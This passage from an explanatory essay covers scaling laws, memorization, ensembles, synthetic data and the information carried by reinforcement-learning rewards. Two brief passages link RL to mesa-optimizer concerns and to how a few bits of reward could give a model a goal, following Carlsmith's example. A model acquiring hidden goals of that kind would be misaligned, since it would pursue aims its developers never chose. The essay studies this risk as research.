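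When text is scarce enough, the best use of compute can be a model with plenty of spare storage, and this has already happened in small experiments. For 500 million distinct tokens and a large compute budget, the ordinary scaling law recommended a model with 700 million parameters and 10 passes over the text, while a law from Lovelace and colleagues recommended 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had a loss 0.14 nats lower. It had about six times as many parameters as it would need to store its text.

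### Can a model be too large for its data?

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a law in which a model can be too large even with unlimited compute. They combine three sources of difficulty:

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c · N^γ/U^δ.

The first is undercapacity, from having too few parameters. The second is undertraining, from processing too few tokens, whether new or repeated. The third is overfitting, which grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the amount of distinct data. The loss is then

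L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h),

where L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. This keeps the predicted loss between E and L₀.

With unlimited training, the undertraining term disappears. A larger model then has less undercapacity but more overfitting, and the two balance at

N* = (α · a · U^δ / (γ · c))^(1/(α+γ)).

Beyond this size, the best achievable loss gets worse. More distinct data raises N*.

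Bryant and Liu tested their law on image classifiers, a physics simulator, small language models and five published sets of language-model runs. In 16 of 18 tests on runs larger than those used to fit the laws, theirs predicted the loss better than any rival law. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best model size was about 250,000 parameters.

The MNIST result doesn't settle whether N* is the size at which a network can memorize its data. The 60,000 labels contain about 200,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing them takes 55,000 parameters, well below the best size. At 0.785 bits per parameter, the amount small transformers stored when they memorized random labels, it takes 254,000, almost exactly the best size.

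Kim and colleagues show that the best size also depends on how developers train the model. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. Storing that text would take about 144 million parameters on the illustrative values, so the smallest model had just about enough room and the largest had almost ten times the room required.

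With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million parameters, as Bryant and Liu's law would lead us to expect. Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes separately for each size. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, over 30 times the usual value. With these settings, loss fell steadily as the models grew:

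L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

with N in billions. Bryant and Liu expect such differences, since they say that their constants hold only for one training recipe.

So a model with enough capacity for all its text can still be short of parameters, in the sense that adding more would lower its loss. The tuned model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, and the fit predicts 3.43 with unlimited parameters. Whether extra parameters helped depended on the weight decay, so the same model could be short of parameters at one setting and too large at another.

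The models had room for the text but may not have stored it. The best tuned runs made 8 or 16 passes, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed 100 exposures to store even 1 bit per parameter. But with the usual weight decay, every increase in the number of passes lowered the loss on the training text, even after the loss on new text had begun to rise. With the number of passes fixed at four, increasing the model's size also lowered the loss on the training text and eventually raised it on new text. This is indirect evidence of memorization, since the team didn't measure how many bits the models had stored about particular passages.

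### Several small models instead of one large one

Kim and colleagues got much better results from ensembles. They trained several models on the same 200 million tokens, each with different random starting weights and a different text order. To predict the next token, they averaged the models' log probabilities and rescaled the resulting probabilities to add up to one.

| Method, with 200 million tokens of text | Loss on new text |
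|---|---|
| Best single model with the usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| One tuned model, 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| One tuned model, unlimited parameters (predicted) | 3.43 |
| Eight models, 300 million parameters each | 3.32 |
| One model, 300 million parameters, that learned from those eight | 3.36 |
| Unlimited number of models, each with unlimited parameters (predicted) | 3.17 |

Even an ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the prediction for a single model of unlimited size. The team estimates that the standard method would need about five times as much text to reach the loss in the last row. That figure relies on several extrapolations, but an actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text.

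A single model with 1.4 billion parameters has room for four of the smaller models, so a lack of storage can't be what limits its performance. Kim and colleagues suggest an explanation from earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li. When any one of several clues in the text is enough to predict a word, a single model tends to learn one clue and stop, while separately trained models learn different ones. In an early test, the team trained ten models jointly as if they were one network, and this improved the loss by only 0.02 over a single model. The benefit seems to come from training the models separately rather than from having more weights.

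The fifth row of the table supports this. The team had the eight models write new text, then trained a fresh model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model kept most of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of its parameters. A network with 300 million parameters therefore had room for much better predictions than ordinary training on the same original text had produced.

### Does synthetic text add information?

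When a training set includes text written by models, its token count is a poor guide to how much information it holds. The model that learned from the eight others processed about 33 billion tokens, or 111 per parameter. If those were all distinct human text, they would hold about 80 times as much information as the model's weights could store. But only 209 million were distinct human tokens, which hold about half of what the weights could store.

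The ensemble had learned language only from those same tokens, so its text could add no information about the world. The text did contain new random choices of wording, and a model would need many bits to reproduce it exactly. But those bits are noise, like the answers in the die-rolled table, and storing them wouldn't help the model predict human text.

Training on text can help a model even when the text adds no information. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters write training text for a new model of the same size. The first model had a loss of 3.71. The new one reached 3.44 when half of its training tokens were real and half synthetic, but a worse 4.07 when all were synthetic. The team attributes the improvement to the new model combining what its teacher learned with what it learns from the real text, much as an ensemble of two models would.

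Synthetic text can add information when it comes from outside the training set. If a larger model rewrites a web page, it may add facts from its own training, and a program that tests solutions to coding problems adds information about which ones work. Rewriting also gives a model more exposures to a fact without repeating any one sentence. Kim and colleagues note that developers of leading open models, including Kimi K2, have used rewritten text. Kimi K2's training text would hold 11 times as much information as the model's weights could store if every token were new, as the calculation assumed. Because some of the text was rewritten, the true ratio is probably lower.

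### Would regularization bring the pressure back?

If scarce data left models with spare room, they would no longer need compact solutions to fit the data. Strong weight decay might still push them towards such solutions, as it did in the grokking experiments, where it favoured whichever circuit needed smaller weights.

The weight decay in Kim and colleagues' tuned runs is strong enough to make this plausible. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for about 6,100 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and fell to zero. At a weight decay of 3.2, a weight that nothing reinforced would shrink by a factor of more than 10,000 over the run. At the usual weight decay of 0.1 and the same learning rate, it would lose only about a quarter of its size. So whatever the tuned model kept must have been useful often enough for training to keep rebuilding it.

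Lovelace and colleagues found that, with repeated text, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%, and raising it to 3.0 cut it by about 97%. With 500 million distinct tokens and a large compute budget, they trained the configuration their law predicted would be best for each weight decay. The model with a weight decay of 1.0 had half as many parameters as the one with 0.1, and its loss was 0.09 nats lower.

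On text that models saw only once, strong decay raised the loss at every compute budget. The team suggests that it reduces a model's effective capacity, which would make it act like having fewer parameters. Their fitted constants only partly support this. Raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the parameter term for a model with 250 million parameters by 0.08 nats, but it increased E, the loss that no number of parameters would remove, by 0.21 nats. Fits of this kind often can't separate the terms reliably, so this is weak evidence either way.

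Even if weight decay favours general circuits, repetition may work against them, because it adds exposures without adding different examples. A network that sees 500 modular sums 16 times each has more chances to memorize them, but still has only 500 answers to store. In Varma and colleagues' experiments, that was too few for the network to end up using the general rule instead of memorized answers. Rare skills in a repeated training set may also have too few different examples for this to happen, while common skills have more than enough.

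Kim and colleagues also got their best predictions by combining models that were less heavily regularized. Large ensembles usually did best when each member had half the weight decay and twice the number of passes over the data that would be best for it alone. Each member then overfits more, but averaging their predictions removes much of the harm. A developer with scarce text and plenty of compute might therefore choose a group of models that memorize more over one model under strong pressure to be compact.

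Both teams judged their models by loss and benchmark scores and didn't examine which circuits the models had learned. A more direct test would plant tasks with a short rule, such as modular addition, in a small training set and repeat the set with weak and strong weight decay. The number of different examples would have to vary separately from the number of repeats. If models learned the rule from fewer examples under strong decay, then decay would be causing some of the compression that the argument attributes to a shortage of parameters.

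## Are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning short of parameters?

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning rewards results however the model gets them, so it is a likely stage for a model to pick up the goal-directed behaviour that people worry about in mesa-optimizers.

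A model can be short of parameters during pretraining and still have plenty for what it learns afterwards, because rewards carry far less information than text.

### At most one bit per attempt

If a model succeeds with probability p, a reward that records only success or failure carries H(p) bits on average, where H is the formula used earlier for the number of bits needed to record which weights pruning removes. That is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 0 bits when it always fails.

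The attempts can be very long. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition. At 1 bit per token, supervised training on a text of that length could supply about 12,000 bits.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) works this out for policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. After each attempt, the update to the weights is

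update = (the direction that makes this attempt more likely) × (advantage),

where the advantage is how far the reward was above or below the average for that problem. The direction depends only on what the model wrote, and the model wrote it before receiving the reward. So only the advantage can carry new information about what earns reward. If it has B possible values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, however large the model is.

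### Training a small set of added weights

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small number of trainable parameters should be enough to hold it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes it possible to test this. It freezes each weight matrix W of the finished model and adds a trainable correction:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a constant, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but at rank 1 its correction has only 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192. The full set of corrections is called an adapter.

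In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The reward for each attempt carried at most 1 bit, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits in total. The lab puts the smallest adapter, at rank 1, at 3 million parameters, though its count for rank 256 implies 2.7 million. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts, 2.7 million parameters could hold 5.4 million bits, about 17 times the maximum the rewards could carry.

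Even a much longer run supplies little information by this measure. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Those 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits. The text that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3 8B held about 39 trillion bits, at the illustrative 2.6 bits per token.

### Where small adapters keep up and where they don't

The rank-1 adapters did as well as training all the weights on two sets of mathematics problems, within the noise of the experiments. The team used a Llama model because Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, adapters of different ranks also improved at almost exactly the same rate as full training. Both kinds of training led the model to check its own work and go back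 when it made a mistake.

In supervised training on larger datasets, however, only high-rank adapters kept up with full training. Lower-rank adapters fell behind after a certain number of steps, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Their loss kept falling after that point, but more slowly. The team thinks these adapters had run out of capacity.

Performance depended on more than the number of parameters. An adapter with 250 million parameters in the attention layers did worse than one with 240 million in the MLP layers. Processing more examples per step also hurt adapters more than it hurt full training, and raising the rank didn't help. An adapter that falls behind full training may therefore be hard to train rather than too small.

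Extra parameters can even hurt performance. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems with adapters of eight sizes. The model solved 79% of test problems with a rank-1 adapter, 73% with rank 64 and only 5% with rank 128. The larger adapters can represent anything the smaller ones can, so they failed because of training, not a lack of capacity. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse, and Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to training details such as batch size and the learning-rate schedule. They also tried two other models of about the same size, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, and neither reached 4% with any adapter. How much reinforcement learning can achieve with few parameters seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

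### How much an adapter can hold

The comparison between rewards and adapters uses a figure of 2 bits per parameter, which comes from networks trained from scratch. An adapter might hold less, because it can influence the output only through the frozen network around it. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* measured this with random tokens, again in sequences of 704 bits. Before an adapter is trained, pretrained models predict such sequences worse than uniform guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, needs 1,068 bits for an average sequence. The study counts only the bits saved below 704 as memorization, so an adapter must first make the model's predictions as good as uniform guessing.

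| What the researchers trained | Trainable parameters | Training steps | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of a small model | 2.2 million | 256,000 | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter on that model | 197,000 | 256,000 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on its MLP layers only | 38,000 | 256,000 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on its attention layers only | 37,000 | 256,000 | 2.03 |
| Rank-1 adapter on that model | 12,000 | 256,000 | 2.39 |
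| Rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B | 550,000 | 64,000 | 2.53 |
| Rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.15 million | 16,000 | 2.00 |

So 2 bits per parameter is a reasonable figure for adapters on these models. The researchers warn that all their measurements are lower bounds, because the amount stored was still rising when training stopped, by 2–7% for each doubling of training time on the small model and by 6–8% on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They didn't test any model above 1.5 billion parameters. But the rewards in the Llama example would still fit if its adapter stored only an eighth of a bit per parameter.

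### Thirteen parameters

Even the smallest LoRA adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters has millions of trainable parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains far fewer. For each weight matrix, the method finds the two directions in which the matrix acts most strongly and combines them using fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only how much of each combination to add. Many matrices can share the same adjustments, so the whole adapter can have as few as one trainable parameter.

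They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 7,500 school mathematics problems, making three passes with four attempts per problem each time. The 90,000 rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits. An adapter with 13 parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 208 bits, yet with it the model got 91% of new problems right. Supervised training of an equally small adapter reached only 83%. (The paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so reinforcement learning may have added 15 points or only about 4.)

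Results on harder problems are more convincing. The average score across six mathematics benchmarks was 40.3 before training, 50.1 with 13 trained parameters, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with all 7.6 billion. The 40.3 and 55.2 come from another team's study, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

As text, 208 bits is 26 characters, which is too short for a method of solving word problems and far too short for a table of 7,500 answers. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed, and that training mostly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. All the experiments were on mathematics, so other tasks may need larger updates.

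### Few changed weights, or small changes?

Reinforcement learning seems to change few weights even when developers let it change all of them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had stayed the same, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6–15% had. In two cases, the team repeated the reinforcement learning but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to those from the first run and did at least as well on every test.

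Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the 16-bit weights don't change. Much of this comes from rounding, which makes it weaker evidence that the update is small. A 16-bit weight changes only if it moves by roughly 1/256 of its value. A weight of 0.02 therefore has to move by about 0.00008, and at a typical learning rate one step moves it by about 0.000003. The training program keeps a more precise copy in which small steps add up, but it may take 26 steps in the same direction before the 16-bit weight changes.

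Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a stricter test for changed weights and found that in two long training runs, only 36% and 38% of the weights stayed the same. With a higher learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They think training is still biased toward changing certain parts of the network, because runs with different data and algorithms tend to change the same weights.

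The number of changed weights doesn't reliably show how much a model has learned. Training changed 14% of R1-Zero's 671 billion parameters, or about 94 billion weights, which is nearly 18,000 for every bit of reward. The changes in Mukherjee and colleagues' models also had nearly the highest possible rank, so no small adapter could reproduce them exactly. But rank-1 adapters often perform as well as full training, so much of what full training does to the weights is probably unnecessary.

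### A few bits can select a complex ability

The limit on reward information restricts how much the model learns about what earns reward, but not how complex the resulting behaviour can be. One bit is enough to choose between two programs, even if each is a gigabyte long. If pretraining has already given a model some ability to plan, a few hundred bits might be enough to make it use that ability much more often.

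Reinforcement learning could also give a model a goal without putting pressure on its storage. In Carlsmith's example, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out a model's goal, and the 320,000 bits in the Llama experiment could specify 6,400 such labels, although nobody knows how efficiently training uses the information it gets. If a shortage of parameters did lead the model to learn a compact search procedure, that more likely happened during pretraining, when the model had far more to store.

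Developers could also supply much more information after pretraining. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits, so filling it with one-bit rewards would take about 5,400 times as many attempts as R1-Zero made. But a programming task with 100 tests could return up to 100 bits per attempt. In distillation, a model learns from a stronger model's predictions for every token. At 1 bit per token, 5.3 million texts of 12,000 tokens each would carry 64 billion bits, more than twice what the 8-billion-parameter model could store. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the limit of about 1 bit per attempt may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since a model that also learns to predict its surroundings could learn much more.

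Much of that extra information may not be worth storing. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained ordinary adapters with reinforcement learning, then distilled each one into a tiny adapter of the 13-parameter kind and rounded its values. The tiny adapters kept 84–97% of the performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In mathematics, they also reached about 10% higher training reward than tiny adapters trained directly with reinforcement learning. The larger adapter helped training find a good update, even though a much smaller one could keep most of the performance.

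### Does spare room lead to a table?

A rank-1 adapter has room for the answers to all 10,000 problems in the Llama experiment. If each answer took 10 bits, they would fill about 2% of it. So a shortage of parameters can't explain why reinforcement learning doesn't produce a table of answers.

The tiny adapters show that a model can improve a great deal without one. Zhu, Alur and Kang proved that an update with a short description can't do much better on its training problems than on new ones. With many attempts per problem, the possible gap in accuracy is about

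√((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m),

where C is the size of the update in bits, m is the number of training problems, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and a δ of 5%, the gap is at most about 10 percentage points. For an update of 320,000 bits, the formula gives a gap of more than 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. In four areas, including mathematics and programming, the accuracy that the team could guarantee for its tiny adapters was 9–51% above that of the untrained model. A table of training answers wouldn't help with new problems, so it can't account for that improvement. The guarantee doesn't cover the original adapters, which could hold the same general improvement and a table as well.

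*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* tested directly whether an adapter with 2.2 million parameters stored answers. The answers to some training questions were random two-digit or eight-digit codes that the model could not work out. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in the eight-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none of it, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly and so was almost never rewarded for one.

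Reinforcement learning can still store answers that the model often produces. When a correct attempt earns a reward, the update makes that whole answer more likely, and the answer can contain many more bits than the reward. One experiment tested this with three-digit addition, which the model could already do 77% of the time. After training on 2,000 sums, supervised training and reinforcement learning both reached about 94% on new ones. Supervised training had stored about 193 bits specific to the training sums, and reinforcement learning about 57. A full table of the 2,000 answers would take more than 20,000 bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the adapter had room for over 4 million bits.
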